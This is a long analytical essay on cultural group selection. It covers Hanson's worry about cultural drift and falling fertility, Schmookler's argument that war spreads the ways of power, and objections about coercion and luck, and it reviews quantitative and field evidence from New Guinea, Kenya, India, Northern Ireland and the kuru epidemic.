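Boyd was considering how many people a society needs to keep inventing, whereas in Jones's model the population never stops shrinking. Better institutions let technology reach a higher level before it stalls, but they prevent the stall only if they keep improving as fast as the population falls. They could do that for quite a while. Cold Takes, a blog that summarises another paper on growth, mentions finding more researchers and automating the search for ideas. If one person in a thousand does research now, raising the share to eight in a thousand would keep the number of researchers constant through three halvings of the population, or 180 years at Hanson's middle rate. Ivan doubts that population is the right quantity to follow, since innovation has been so unevenly spread through history. The pause Hanson predicts therefore looks much less certain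 than his arithmetic.

Hanson makes an exception for human-level AI, which could replace the missing workers and keep the economy and innovation growing. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he adds that market competition might keep AI cultures adaptive. He thinks people could prevent this by loving AIs enough to shield them from the market or by fearing them enough to tie them to human culture.

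### The Amish and the Haredim

Hanson expects something like the fall of the Roman Empire, followed by the rise of a culture that kept growing throughout, as he thinks the Christians did in Rome. His candidates include the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, and the Amish, who are Protestants in North America who do without cars and the internet. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers have doubled roughly every twenty years for more than a century. At that rate, there would be about 400 million in 200 years.

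That alone would not make the Amish dominant. But suppose the rest of the world's population peaks at nine billion in 30 years and then halves every 60 years. After two centuries, about 1.3 billion non-Amish people would be left, and the Amish would make up a quarter of humanity. Forty years later, the Amish would be the majority.

Growing groups also lose members. Ivan suggested that devout, high-fertility communities might go on supplying people to secular, low-fertility cities indefinitely, as they seem to have done for centuries. Hanson answers that this flow depends on there being a large, attractive civilisation to join. Once that civilisation had shrunk, people who left the Amish would have little reason to become scientists. The Mormons are an example of a group that opened up. Their church chose in the twentieth century to integrate with the rest of American society, and Hanson estimates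 that Mormon fertility now follows the national decline about twenty years behind.

Commenters on Overcoming Bias called the projection naive, arguing that the Amish and Haredim depend on the societies around them and that three centuries of new technology would change the outcome. Hanson accepted the word "naive" but said he had meant only that the scenario was more likely than any other specific one, not that it was very likely. That is a weak claim, since the most likely of hundreds of possible futures may still be improbable.

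### Whose loss it would be

If the forecast came true, a culture whose members have many children would replace one whose members have few. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, objects that this is selection working "as intended". Hanson urges his listeners to look at culture from the outside and warns that humanity's main engine is broken. Yet the harms he lists, such as centuries with little innovation, less liberty and the loss of much that people have created, are harms by the standards of the culture that would disappear.

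Hanson replied under the post that this was the idea. People value things about their culture that a very different one would discard, and Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. He recommends the outside view because it shows people that their culture is in danger. According to a further reply in the discussion, the fall of such a global culture would also be unusually destructive.

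With this answer, Hanson gives up the claim that selection has failed by its own standard. His theory predicts which culture will last, but he minds the outcome because of modern Western values, above all open inquiry. He admits that he has little to offer people who do not care what happens in three centuries. According to Ivan, Henrich told Hanson that civilisations always collapse and that there are good reasons why this one will.

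Hanson's use of "adaptive" is also open to question, and several of his readers complained that he confuses a culture's success with its members' fertility. Global elite culture spreads very well, since people everywhere adopt it and many risk their lives to move to the countries where it is strongest. Hanson's concern makes most sense as a point about the limits of recruitment, because an order of celibate monks would die out if it persuaded the whole world to join.

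### Remedies

Hanson says people could act at three levels: particular trends, the parameters, and institutions. To raise fertility, he would give parents a share of their children's future taxes, which they could sell immediately for cash. Halberstadt (*Revisiting Hansonian Fertility Policy*, 2026) doubts that parents would accept this, because many people find it distasteful to profit from having children. Halberstadt proposes that the government sell the share to a company and give the parents the proceeds. Even if that worked, Hanson would expect culture to go wrong in other ways, because he regards low fertility as only a symptom.

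Hanson rejects restoring strong selection because it would mean a terrible return to poverty, plague and war. A gentler option is to slow cultural change. A society could require small trials before adopting a new norm, or go further and revive the values of, say, England in 1700 while keeping modern medicine. But it would be hard to tell which of those values made sense only in the conditions of 1700.

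Variety could return if different places were legally free to follow their own norms on family, gender and education while trading peacefully. They would have to limit contact with one another, as the Amish do by refusing cars, or their children would drift back into the common culture. Hanson also wants ten or a hundred times as many new cults, because very few of those founded in recent centuries have become lasting communities with large families. But most people dislike cults and are least tolerant of differences in norms on family, gender and education. Anyone can join the Amish or the Haredim now, which Hanson compares to getting into a lifeboat, but those groups do not share his love of open inquiry.

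Hanson thinks that markets could supply both variety and selection if people let them run more of life. Profit-seeking firms might govern territories, or even raise children and sell them at eighteen, though he knows the law forbids that as slavery. Such firms would try many methods and abandon the ones that failed. They might well produce more children, but those children would not obviously be better off. One reader also objected that capitalist societies already have very low birth rates, partly because companies push employees to put work before family.

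Hanson's favourite solution is futarchy, a form of government he invented, in which voters choose goals and prediction markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Few voters would make great sacrifices to prevent cultural drift, so he would give the government a goal that people could treat as sacred and that a declining civilisation could not reach soon. He suggests settling a million people in space or achieving human immortality. No country has tried futarchy, and he expects people to resent a government that steers their values. He also doesn't think existing governments could prevent cultural drift, since even China's has not raised its birth rate.

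In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he reduces the task to three steps: learning to manage cultures (perhaps starting with firms), building more competent governments, and persuading people to value adaptation. He thinks the last is the hardest. In the early twentieth century, Social Darwinists openly tried to make their societies more adaptive, and their reputation has made that aim taboo.

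## The case that the winners were stronger, not better

Hanson worries about what happens when competition between societies weakens, but other writers doubt that it did much good while it was strong. In most of their objections, they accept that culture helped decide which societies won and deny only that the winners' customs were better for people or morally better. Those who object that history ran only once go further and question whether culture decided the outcome at all.

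### The parable of the tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), Schmookler argues that if people had freely chosen each step in the growth of civilisation because it suited them, life should have improved far more over ten thousand years than he thinks it has. He grants that choice explains a good deal. A cuisine improves because cooks keep what tastes good and swap ingredients with their neighbours, and antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread in the same way. But he thinks another process has narrowed people's choices ever since farming made it possible for societies to expand and threaten one another.

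He asks readers to imagine several tribes living within reach of one another, all but one of which want peace. The exception attacks one tribe, kills its people and takes the land. It conquers a second and remakes it to serve the conquerors. A third flees to a poor, remote place, leaving its territory to the growing empire. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by adopting whatever organisation or weapons made the aggressor dangerous. In all four cases, the aggressor's way of life spreads.

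A single aggressive tribe can end the peace for all its neighbours. Suppose twenty tribes share a region, and each has a one in a hundred chance of turning aggressive in any generation. The chance that all twenty stay peaceful is 82 per cent over one generation, but only 13 per cent over ten. The others could ally against an aggressor, but an alliance strong enough to win is itself a more powerful society than any of its members had been.

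Schmookler finds historical cases of each outcome. The Greek historian Thucydides reports that when the island of Melos resisted Athens, the Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves and sent five hundred colonists to settle there. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the British took about a century to turn forested hills into estates owned by English companies and worked by Tamil labourers from India. Some peoples of the Amazon seem to have retreated from stronger neighbours, though Schmookler thinks retreat is only a temporary escape. Japan industrialised in the nineteenth century after watching European powers divide up much of Asia.

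He thinks that conquerors change a people most when the gap in power is widest. The Romans changed Gaul and Spain, where people still speak languages descended from Latin, more than they changed the Middle East, which already had comparable organisation and technology. The differences that spread most thoroughly are therefore the ones that affect power.

Schmookler calls this process "not hostile to human welfare, simply indifferent". A strong state needs adequately fed people and some public order, so its subjects may get both. He also accepts that conquerors could force people into a better life than they would have chosen. But he compares people in rich, free countries to a dairy cow, which the farmer feeds well only until she is worth more as meat. These points concern whether adaptive societies are also good. Schmookler agrees with Hanson, Richerson and Henrich that differences in organisation,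 technology and belief affect which societies last.

The Mongol conquests of China are the hardest case for Schmookler's theory. Nomads defeated a far more numerous people, then adopted Chinese methods of government because their own could not run a large farming society. Schmookler answers that the nomads were as advanced as anyone in warfare, that China fell when it was divided, and that the real victor is the culture that controls the peace. Each point is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because Chinese culture would count as more powerful whether its armies won or lost. He also admits that the growth of power over history does not prove that selection caused it, since many of the same changes help a society in peaceful pursuits.

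### War also rewards cooperation

The best answer to Schmookler is that a society's power depends partly on whether its members will risk their lives for one another. In a public debate on war and the growth of complex societies, Turchin argued, much as Darwin had, that war weeds out societies whose members will not.

War also favours large societies. When mounted archers from the Eurasian steppe threatened farming peoples in the first millennium BC, the farmers could match them only by uniting in greater numbers. Turchin thinks the world religions made this possible by persuading people to treat fellow believers from other tribes as fully human. Strong states then suppressed banditry and murder, and only a small part of their population had to fight. He concludes that an ordinary person's risk of dying by violence fell.

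A reader of Turchin's blog objected that people are surely no safer than they would have been without war. Turchin called that "impossible optimism", because once somebody invents war it spreads, and pacifist societies disappear. This is close to Schmookler's parable, so the two agree about how war selects societies. But Turchin adds that the selected societies were internally safer, and therefore better for their members in one respect. Whether he is right depends on how violent earlier societies were. He says that he nonetheless hates war and wants other kinds of competition to replace it.

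Cooperation does not have to be voluntary to make a state strong. Schmookler's example is Britain's early industrial workers, who were forced into factories by the loss of their land, were badly paid, and had almost no access to government. But he concedes that ruling by force alone is expensive. Machiavelli thought that Florence would have become master of Tuscany if it had been easy-going with its neighbours rather than rough, whereas the Romans often extended their rule by accepting invitations to settle other peoples' disputes. Competition thus gives conquerors some reason to make their rule tolerable, but much less reason when the conquered are too few or too badly armed to resist.

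### Rules that people did not choose

The anthropologist William Durham complained in 1991 that Boyd and Richerson's theory neglects coercion, and Fracchia and Lewontin raised a similar objection in 2005. In the models, people choose whom to copy, but a ruler can impose a custom on people who would never have copied it. Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, applies this objection to the laboratory evidence, especially Gürerk's experiment, in which people moved to the group that could punish free riders.

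Henrich described the result as cultural group selection in action, but Cofnas sees three differences between the experiment and real life. The players could avoid punishment by choosing the other group, whereas few people can leave their society so easily. Anyone in the punishing group could punish anyone else in it, whereas in most societies the weak cannot punish the strong. And the players chose separately and anonymously, and could not discuss the rules.

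The lack of discussion matters because most players at first joined the group without punishment, and Henrich took this as a sign that people cannot foresee which rules will serve them. In games run by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, groups of eight drew on a shared resource and could talk. When groups could meet and adopt a system of fines before they started, they quickly agreed on one and earned about 95 per cent of the maximum possible, even after paying for the fines. In other runs, groups met only after ten rounds, and just two of four adopted fines. Many who voted against had experienced an especially costly version in an earlier experiment. People who can talk may therefore foresee more than Henrich thought, although small groups in a laboratory have a much easier task than a kingdom.

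Cofnas's example of large-scale coercion is the Alhambra Decree of 1492, in which Isabella and Ferdinand ordered the Jews of Spain to convert, leave or die. More than two-thirds of those who had not already converted became Catholic, at least in name. Lewontin's example was the German settlement of 1555, which let each prince enforce his religion in his own lands. The philosopher Tim Lewens replied that the princes mostly enforced whichever religion already prevailed, and that religious minorities did not always convert. So rulers cannot change beliefs at will, but they can sometimes change them a great deal, as in Spain.

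Copying between groups can involve power too. The Irakia Awa of New Guinea adopted the pig-rearing methods of their more prosperous neighbours, the Fore, after a council of senior men decided to. When some younger men later wanted to give up pigs, the elders refused to discuss it and called them lazy. But other young people gave up pigs after becoming Seventh-day Adventists, whose church forbids pork, and they faced no serious punishment. The elders therefore had some power over villagers who disagreed with the decision, but it was limited.

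When a custom spreads by decree, its spread is not evidence that it suits the people who keep it. The conversions of Spanish Jews under the 1492 decree do not show whether Catholic or Jewish life was better. Coercion therefore mainly undermines the inference that an adaptive custom is a good one. It also weakens the claim that every surviving custom helped its group win, since some may have spread only because powerful people happened to hold them. Culture still affects the outcome. Spanish soldiers carried out the decree because they accepted the monarchy's authority, which people learn to do.

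Cofnas also denies that coercion always serves the few. He thinks the majority in early foraging bands deliberately imposed rules, such as sharing meat, that they expected to benefit everyone. Among the Mbuti of central Africa, a hunter named Cephu secretly moved his net ahead of the others' to catch more game. When the camp found out, he argued that he was a chief, and someone told him to go and be a chief elsewhere. His family could not have survived alone, so he apologised and handed over his meat. Cephu had no real choice, but the rule he had broken probably benefited nearly everyone in the camp, including him on most days.

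The strongest reply for the hopeful view is that people do sometimes choose freely between societies. In small societies of the past, as well as today, people have tended to move towards richer, safer and more just places. IZA World of Labor's *Demographic and economic determinants of migration* lists income differences and the presence of earlier migrants among the main influences on migration now, but also mentions clean air and democratic politics. Restrictive policies are the largest obstacle to migration, so many people who would like to move cannot.

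Migration to a society is some evidence that it is good to live in, but it does not show which of its customs the migrants value. A country may be rich because of its soil, its oil or its past conquests, and someone who moves there for a higher wage may dislike its family life. People can also move only to societies that still exist, which excludes any that an empire destroyed.

### One run of history

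The societies that won often differed from the losers in land, crops, animals and germs as well as in culture, and any of these could have decided the contest. Nobody can rerun history with the customs swapped to test whether culture made the difference.

According to the IMF (2025), little more than 600 Spaniards reached Mexico in 1519, and within a century the population of the Aztec empire had fallen from 20 million to just over a million. Many died by violence, but most died of diseases to which they had little resistance. The Aztecs might have won if the Spaniards had been the ones without immunity, so the Spanish victory does not by itself show that Spain had better institutions.

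It is hard to tell whether a custom helped a people win, partly because a single victory is weak evidence. If two rival peoples differ in one custom that has no effect on who wins, the people with the custom will still win half the time. Luck would be unlikely to explain ten wins in ten contests, since the chance of that is one in 1,024, but this holds only if the contests are independent. Ten victorious nations that all inherited a custom from one ancestor are closer to a single case than to ten.

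Smith regards some of the evidence for competition between groups as irrefutable, because larger and better organised groups with better technology have displaced others throughout history. This does not show where the size, organisation and technology came from. Smith also notes that people adjust how they share and cooperate to local conditions, such as how scarce resources are, how often war occurs and how much luck matters in getting food. A people might therefore cooperate well, and win, because of where it lives rather than because of any inherited custom.

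Unlike the others, this objection challenges the claim that culture decided the outcome. If it is right, the winning customs may not even have been more adaptive. It also damages Schmookler's theory, because a disease that destroys the more capable society does not select for the ways of power.

The best reply is that parts of history did run more than once. Schmookler counts seven places where people domesticated plants and animals and went on to build cities, states and empires, and he finds that domination, slavery and strife emerged in all seven. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of seven such results would be one in 128. That figure overstates his case, because he counts only places that reached full-scale civilisation, and empires involve domination almost by definition. A fair test would include the farming peoples who never built states. Turchin's theory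 offers one, since he expects war to produce large states on plains, where the losers have nowhere to hide, and not in mountains, where they can retreat. But if he is right, large states arose partly because of where people happened to live.

The seven origins of civilisation therefore support the claim that competing farming societies tend to become larger and more powerful. They are much weaker evidence that a particular winner had the better culture. We cannot tell from them whether Spain beat Mexico because of its laws, its steel or its germs.

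### Judges whom the winners raised

Most people who judge which culture was best grew up in a culture that won. Settled peoples also wrote almost all the histories, and Schmookler thinks this is one reason readers regard steppe nomads with fear and condescension. The nineteenth-century American historian Francis Parkman wrote of the American Indian that "he and his forest must perish together", because he would not learn the arts of civilisation. On that view, the losers were at fault for refusing to become like the winners.

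The bias can also enter through the choice of what to measure. Steiner (2020), in *Exceptions to the rule*, argues that theorists of cultural evolution carry a Eurocentric assumption that cultures progress from simple to complex, and so treat long periods without new tools as stagnation. His example is the Acheulian, the long age of stone hand-axes, in which he thinks memory, imitation and social learning developed greatly while the tools hardly changed. This is difficult to check, because his evidence for early minds consists largely of hand-axes and marks carved in rock. But even if he is wrong about the Acheulian, the measurement problem remains, because tools survive in the ground, while songs, stories and rules about sharing usually leave nothing for an archaeologist to count.

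Values can be biased in the same way. If Overton's great-grandchildren write the history of the valley, they may praise early marriage and large families, and pity the people of Netherby for having so few children. Even when the defeated admire the winners, that is uncertain evidence that the winners were better. Schmookler suggests that colonised peoples often came to value the power that had humiliated them and lost respect for traditions that had failed to protect them.

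This undermines the inference from winning to merit, though it has no bearing on whether culture decided who won. The inference would fail completely if every standard came from the winners, but some do not. Parents in Overton, Netherby and Melos would all have preferred their children to live, and people on both sides of a conquest dislike hunger. Winners also sometimes adopt the losers' standards, as the Mongols did when they took up Chinese ways of governing. And some of the harshest critics of the winning societies, including Schmookler and Huxley, grew up in them.

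Measures such as child deaths, hunger and hours of work therefore allow a fairer comparison, provided there is evidence for both sides. But a historian who finds that one society gave people longer lives and another gave them more freedom still has to weigh one against the other, and the historian's own culture will have influenced that judgment.

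## Whether groups have been selected for their cultures, and how fast

How much competition between groups could have improved or worsened human cultures depends on how strong it was and how quickly it worked. Researchers have tried to measure both, mostly in small societies.

### How much groups have to differ

Cultural FST is the share of cultural variation that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of cultural traits, and 1 when the members of each group are all alike but the groups differ. Geneticists developed the measure to study inbreeding and differences between populations, and researchers who study culture borrowed it.

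Suppose a valley has two villages of equal size, and half of the valley's people pay into a fund for repairing the flood bank. For a custom that people either keep or don't, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who keep it, so the valley's total is 0.25. If 60 per cent pay in one village and 40 per cent in the other, each village is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance between villages is 0.1², or 0.01. FST, the share of the total variance that lies between villages, is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. If 90 per cent pay in one village and 10 per cent in the other, FST is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

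Paying into the fund costs the payer something, so it can spread only if the benefit to the village makes up for this. Let each payer lose *c*, counted in surviving children. Let *b* be the number of extra children per person in a village where everyone pays, compared with one where nobody does, after subtracting what the payers lose. Inside each village, payers leave fewer children than non-payers, which pulls the custom down in proportion to the variation within villages, 1 − FST. Villages with more payers grow faster, which pushes the custom up in proportion to FST. It gains ground in the valley as a whole if *b* × FST is larger than *c* × (1 − FST), or

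*b*/*c* > (1 − FST)/FST.

At an FST of 0.04, the benefit must be more than 24 times the cost. If families that pay have 1 per cent fewer children, a village of payers must outgrow a village of non-payers by more than 24 per cent per generation. At an FST of 0.64, growing a little over half of 1 per cent faster is enough. The condition covers one generation at a time. Non-payers keep increasing their share of each village, so the custom goes on spreading only if something, such as conformity or punishment, keeps the villages different.

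In 2009 Bell, Richerson and McElreath applied this condition to real data. They measured cultural differences with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes, and took genetic differences from published data. Between neighbouring populations, FST was typically about 0.005 for genes and 0.08 for culture, so the benefit must exceed 199 times the cost for a genetic trait but only about 11.5 times for a cultural one. A gene that reduced its carriers' number of children by 1 per cent would have to make the group almost three times as large as its rival in every generation. A norm with the same cost would have to make the group about 11.5 per cent larger, which a good system of irrigation or defence might do.

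### What the survey figures can bear

*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson et al., 2016) uses opinion polls to calculate cultural FST for many more pairs of groups. The table gives some of these values and the benefit-to-cost ratio each implies.

| Groups compared | Subject | FST | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims and Christians in an Arab opinion survey, 2008 | Likelihood of peace or war with Israel | 0.009 | 110 |
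| Church of England members and Catholics, 1982 | Abortion law | 0.060 | 16 |
| Five ethnic groups in Afghanistan, 2006 | The war and foreign powers | 0.065 | 14 |
| Very liberal and very conservative Californians | The environment | 0.277 | 2.6 |
| Saudi Arabia and Lebanon, 2008 | Women's right to work outside the home | 0.591 | 0.7 |

Most of these values are high enough to make selection between groups possible, but they do not show that it has happened. Californian liberals and conservatives, for example, do not conquer each other, and a voter can quickly change sides. Survey answers may also reflect people's present circumstances. Richerson et al. admit that they cannot tell how much of the variation is inherited custom, and that countries are seldom the most important units in competition.

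People may not act on their stated opinions either. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably borrowed from richer neighbours, but they invest more in their daughters, who have better marriage prospects than their sons because the Mukogodo are poor.

Researchers also have to choose where to draw the line around a group. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites estimates of 0.10 to 0.20 for differences between countries and up to 0.12 for differences within a single country, so some regions of one nation differ as much as some pairs of nations do. Ross and Atkinson found that geographical distance explained more of the variation in folktales than group boundaries did. Hanson has conceded a similar point about his own theory in *Cultural Network Structure*, on Overcoming Bias, where he calls counting cultures a sloppy way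 to measure variety, since people cluster at many scales and each kind of behaviour has its own network. He now prefers to ask how many more ties people have inside their clusters than outside them.

The condition comes from the model in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, and it holds only for customs in which each cooperator gives up the same amount and adds the same benefit whatever other people do. Clearing the irrigation channel in Alder is different because shirkers there end up worse off, so even a small advantage over other villages can spread the custom through Alder's growth. But a wide gap between villages can hinder copying, since the first person in Birch to imitate Alder gains almost nothing from the work.

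### How often groups disappeared in New Guinea

Testing whether groups are selected requires counting the ones that disappear. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson did this in 1995, using the work of early ethnographers in New Guinea. Many of the ethnographers described wars between neighbouring groups, and about half mentioned local groups that had ceased to exist. Only five gave enough detail to estimate how often this happened.

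Among the Mae Enga, five of 14 groups disappeared in 50 years, or 18 per cent per generation of 25 years. The Mendi lost three of nine groups in 50 years, or 17 per cent per generation. In the Tor district, four of 26 groups disappeared in 40 years, or about 10 per cent per generation. The Fore and their neighbours the Usurufa lost one of between eight and 24 groups in ten years, so their rate could be from 10 to 31 per cent per generation. The Maring lost one group in 25 years.

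Few of these groups died out physically. Typically a group weakened over years of fighting and then suffered a bad defeat, and its members took refuge with relatives and friends elsewhere. Meanwhile successful groups grew and split. Selection of this kind can spread a custom only if the refugees adopt their hosts' customs.

Soltis and his co-authors concluded that a custom that helps groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such a region. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose groups without the custom disappear at the observed rate, groups with it never do, and the survivors divide to fill the empty places. At 18 per cent per generation, the custom spreads from a tenth of the groups to nine tenths in about 22 generations, or 550 years. At 10 per cent, this takes about 42 generations, or 1,040 years.

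This is close to the fastest possible case, because in it every defeat results from the lack of one custom. If groups with the custom still disappeared at a rate of 13.5 per cent and groups without it at 18 per cent, the same spread would take about 2,000 years. New Guinea may also have been more warlike than most places, and five cases is a small sample.

Richerson et al. think the estimate fits the gradual growth of societies in size and complexity over the past 10,000 years. That is long enough for ten or twenty such spreads in succession, and for more if several customs spread together. Spread at that rate is far too slow to explain changes that take a century or two. The sweet potato probably reached the New Guinea highlands only about 300 years ago, and it allowed people to feed many more children and pigs. A custom that suited the older way of farming could still have been spreading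 after the reasons for it had gone. At present growth rates, the world economy would double about 25 times in 500 years. Modern norms have therefore changed by some faster route, such as imitation, migration or decisions that people make within their own group.

New Guinea's rates also count against Hanson's picture of 1700, in which neighbours soon absorbed any village with a harmful marriage custom. At those rates, war would have taken many centuries to eliminate such villages, and a mildly harmful custom could have lasted far longer.

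### Raiders in Kenya

The Turkana are the theory's best-known living example. Mathew and Boyd found that about half of the deaths among Turkana men came from raids between the Turkana and other peoples, and 1 per cent from violence among the Turkana themselves. A warrior who deserts or shows cowardice risks a beating from men of his own age group, who may also make him give up an animal. Richerson et al. consider this strong support for cultural group selection, because the raiders' solidarity extends to the same group that competes with other peoples.

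The study shows that punishment by peers can sustain cooperation in very dangerous raids among men who hardly know each other. But no one has observed the norm spreading, and the raiders also have an ordinary motive, which is the cattle they bring home. To connect the norm with selection, researchers would need evidence that peoples with weaker rules about cowardice lost land or members to the Turkana.

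Carla Handley and Mathew later tested a different prediction in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. If selection acts on groups that share norms, people should cooperate most readily with those whose norms resemble their own. Handley and Mathew questioned 759 people from four herding peoples of Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. Cultural FST between the peoples was about ten times the usual genetic FST. People were more willing to cooperate with members of culturally similar groups, and norms about raiding had the strongest effect. The causation could also run the other way, since peoples who already trade and intermarry may come to share norms.

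### Studies that went against the theory

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace argued in 2011 that comparisons between peoples fail to separate culture from circumstances, because researchers usually visit only one community of each people. They worked in many villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. In 14 villages, people played a game in which they contributed to a common pool that the experimenter enlarged and shared out equally. In another test, people divided some salt between themselves and other villagers. Behaviour varied between the villages about as much as it had between whole peoples in earlier studies. Village size and the players' age and sex explained part of the variation, so people may have been responding to local conditions rather than following a norm of their people.

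Richerson et al. replied that norms might differ between villages or between men and women. They added that Henrich's team had found similar variation between communities but more between cultures. They also denied that the theory favours the ethnic group over other units. People share salt within villages, so the village is the relevant group for that custom. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. Similar behaviour across all the villages would have suggested selection between peoples, and when villages differ, a supporter can suspect selection between villages.

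In a further experiment in 2014, Lamba had villagers play the game twice. Some moved towards the average contribution and others towards the one that paid best, but the most common response was to change nothing, so the evidence of copying was weak. The reply was that a single brief lesson can hardly alter habits formed over a lifetime. That is fair, but it also means we can't learn much from such short experiments in either direction.

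Some theorists expect conflict with outsiders to make people more generous to their own side, because groups that responded that way would have won more often. Antonio Silva and Mace tested this in Northern Ireland, where Catholics and Protestants had a long history of violent conflict. They measured generosity by asking for donations to schools and charities and by leaving stamped letters in the street to see whether people would post them. Where conflict was greater, people gave less to the other side's schools and returned fewer of its letters, but they were no more helpful to their own side. Wealth and social position affected people's helpfulness much more than conflict did.

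Richerson et al. replied that their theory does not require love of one's own group and hatred of others to go together. Peaceful neighbours can trade and form alliances, so groups that can't get on with anybody should tend to lose. The Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America for a long time partly because they allied with other peoples. The Northern Irish result therefore counts against a narrower theory, in which war produces loyalty and hostility together. Even so, it removes one piece of evidence that people might have expected from a long history of group conflict.

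In *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, Acedo-Carmona and Gomila (2016) studied two regions where many ethnic groups live side by side. They expected that if cultural groups were the units of selection, people would cooperate equally with all members of their own group, and one culture would have displaced or absorbed the others after such long contact. Instead, people relied on small "trust circles" of friends and relatives with whom they had a history of mutual help. In both regions, groups with different languages still live together and cooperate, although some are richer and have higher standing.

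Neither expectation follows strictly from the theory. A Turkana warrior can trust his cousins most and still raid beside strangers. To explain why many cultures survive, Richerson et al. replied that there may be several equally good ways to organise a society, and that local groups often run their own affairs better than a state would. Villagers around Lake Titicaca, for example, defend fishing territories that Peruvian law does not recognise, against both state officials and neighbouring villages. Acedo-Carmona and Gomila have a stronger point when they say that people do not choose their culture as they might choose a tool. Familiarity and belonging hold people to their own group even when another does better. Where that is so, imitation and migration will be slower than in the models, and more of the change will have to come slowly, through the growth of some groups and the defeat of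 others.

*Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, the reply to the commentators, reports that most of them thought the process played some part in human evolution, though some were much more sceptical. It agrees with Mace and Silva that cultural group selection is a framework and not an explanation in itself, so researchers have to show in each case that a cultural difference affected the result of a contest. It does not object to treating growth, imitation and migration as three separate processes, and it accepts that some customs spread without helping any group. Keeping pets, for example, spreads like a fashion, while smoking and eating fast food do harm.

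### What has good support and what does not

Daniel Smith's 2020 review separates the claim that groups compete from claims about what keeps their members cooperating. The first claim is secure, and customs can last long enough for competition to act on them. In a comparison of 277 African societies, Guglielmino and colleagues found that customs of family and kinship correlated strongly with language group, as one would expect if children inherited both from their elders. But foragers' food-sharing customs show little trace of ancestry and can change within a generation.

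Smith finds much less support for the idea that people conform to the majority even when doing so leaves them worse off. In experiments, people tend to copy whoever earns most, and since the highest earners are often the most selfish, copying can reduce cooperation. He also doubts that people punish rule-breakers simply for breaking rules. When experimenters gave players different reasons to punish, the players behaved as if they wanted better treatment from the offender in future. That makes punishment less automatic than the theory requires, and probably less able to keep a useless rule in place.

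Groups also improve their rules without a rival to copy or fear. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting over the best spots and depleting the stock. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a list of named fishing sites and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved to the next site every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Anyone who stayed put had to face the man whose turn it was. According to Smith, the fishermen did not copy a more successful village.

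One such village does not show how often reform succeeds, since researchers may have been less likely to study villages that tried and failed. Still, it is some evidence against the view that groups are stuck with their norms until competition replaces them.

### Norms that serve the people who adopt them

Smith's view that people redesign their own rules is close to what the psychologist Nicolas Baumard and the biologist Jean-Baptiste André call the ecological approach to culture. In their view, natural selection gave people minds that judge what will serve them in their situation. People invent, adopt, alter and drop norms accordingly, and a population's culture changes mainly because its circumstances do. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed to Baumard and André's work when questioning Hanson's claim that most scholars of cultural evolution see group selection as a key force.

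If people choose norms to suit their interests, peoples in similar circumstances should have similar norms whatever their ancestry, and norms should change soon after circumstances do. If people inherit norms and competition between groups selects among them, related peoples should stay alike even in different places. There is evidence for both predictions. A survey of 60 cultures found that people everywhere approved of much the same things, including helping kin, returning favours and bravery, which suggests that norms vary less than they would if punishment had fixed them at random. Yet farmers and foragers in the same environment often continue to live differently, partly because each people has inherited its own skills, tools and habits.

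The disagreement is sharpest over rules made by the powerful. Singh and colleagues argue that leaders serving their own interests will often make rules that help everyone. Among the Cheyenne of North America, chiefs announced that nobody might borrow a horse without asking, and that they would whip anyone who tried to keep one. The chiefs benefited from order too. Richerson et al. ask why the chiefs did not keep the stolen horses for themselves, or punish only men they disliked. They think competition between groups weeds out those whose leaders make such selfish rules. But Cheyenne chiefs needed followers, who could have ignored a greedy chief or moved to another camp, and that may be enough to explain the rule.

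If Baumard and André are right, cultures could suit their members fairly well even if no group had ever defeated another. How well a norm suited someone would depend on their power to refuse it, so slaves, captives and young wives might get very little from the norms of a society that worked well for its older men.

### Kuru, and customs that harm

A custom that kills people should disappear quickly on either account. Among the Fore of New Guinea's eastern highlands, whose neighbours copied their way of raising pigs, women and children mourned dead relatives by eating their bodies, including the brain. The anthropologist Shirley Lindenbaum reports that the Fore adopted the practice from peoples to their north around the end of the nineteenth century. Some decades later, people began to die of kuru, a brain disease that causes tremors and loss of control over movement. Misshapen proteins called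 prions cause kuru, and mourners caught it by eating or handling infected tissue. Between 1957 and 1968, it killed more than 1,100 people in a South Fore population of about 8,000, most of them women.

That is a little over 1 per cent of the population every year, an enormous loss for one custom. Even if villages that held the feasts shrank at that rate while the others stayed the same size, the feasting villages would take nearly four centuries to fall from 90 per cent of the region's population to 10 per cent.

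Imitating other groups could have ended the feasts faster, but the Fore had adopted the feasts by imitation. They had little chance of linking the feasts to kuru, because symptoms appeared at least several years after a feast and sometimes more than fifty years later. Most Fore blamed sorcerers for the disease. In the 1950s the Australian administration and missionaries ended the feasts without knowing that the feasts caused kuru, and nobody born after about 1960 is known to have caught it.

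The kuru case covers only a short period. The feasts may have been harmless until somebody with the disease died and was eaten, and selection then had about two generations to act before outsiders intervened. Over several centuries the Fore might have been replaced, or might have guessed the cause. But the case does show that selection can fail to remove even a lethal custom promptly. It is also a problem for the ecological approach, because people can follow their interests only as far as they understand what is hurting them.

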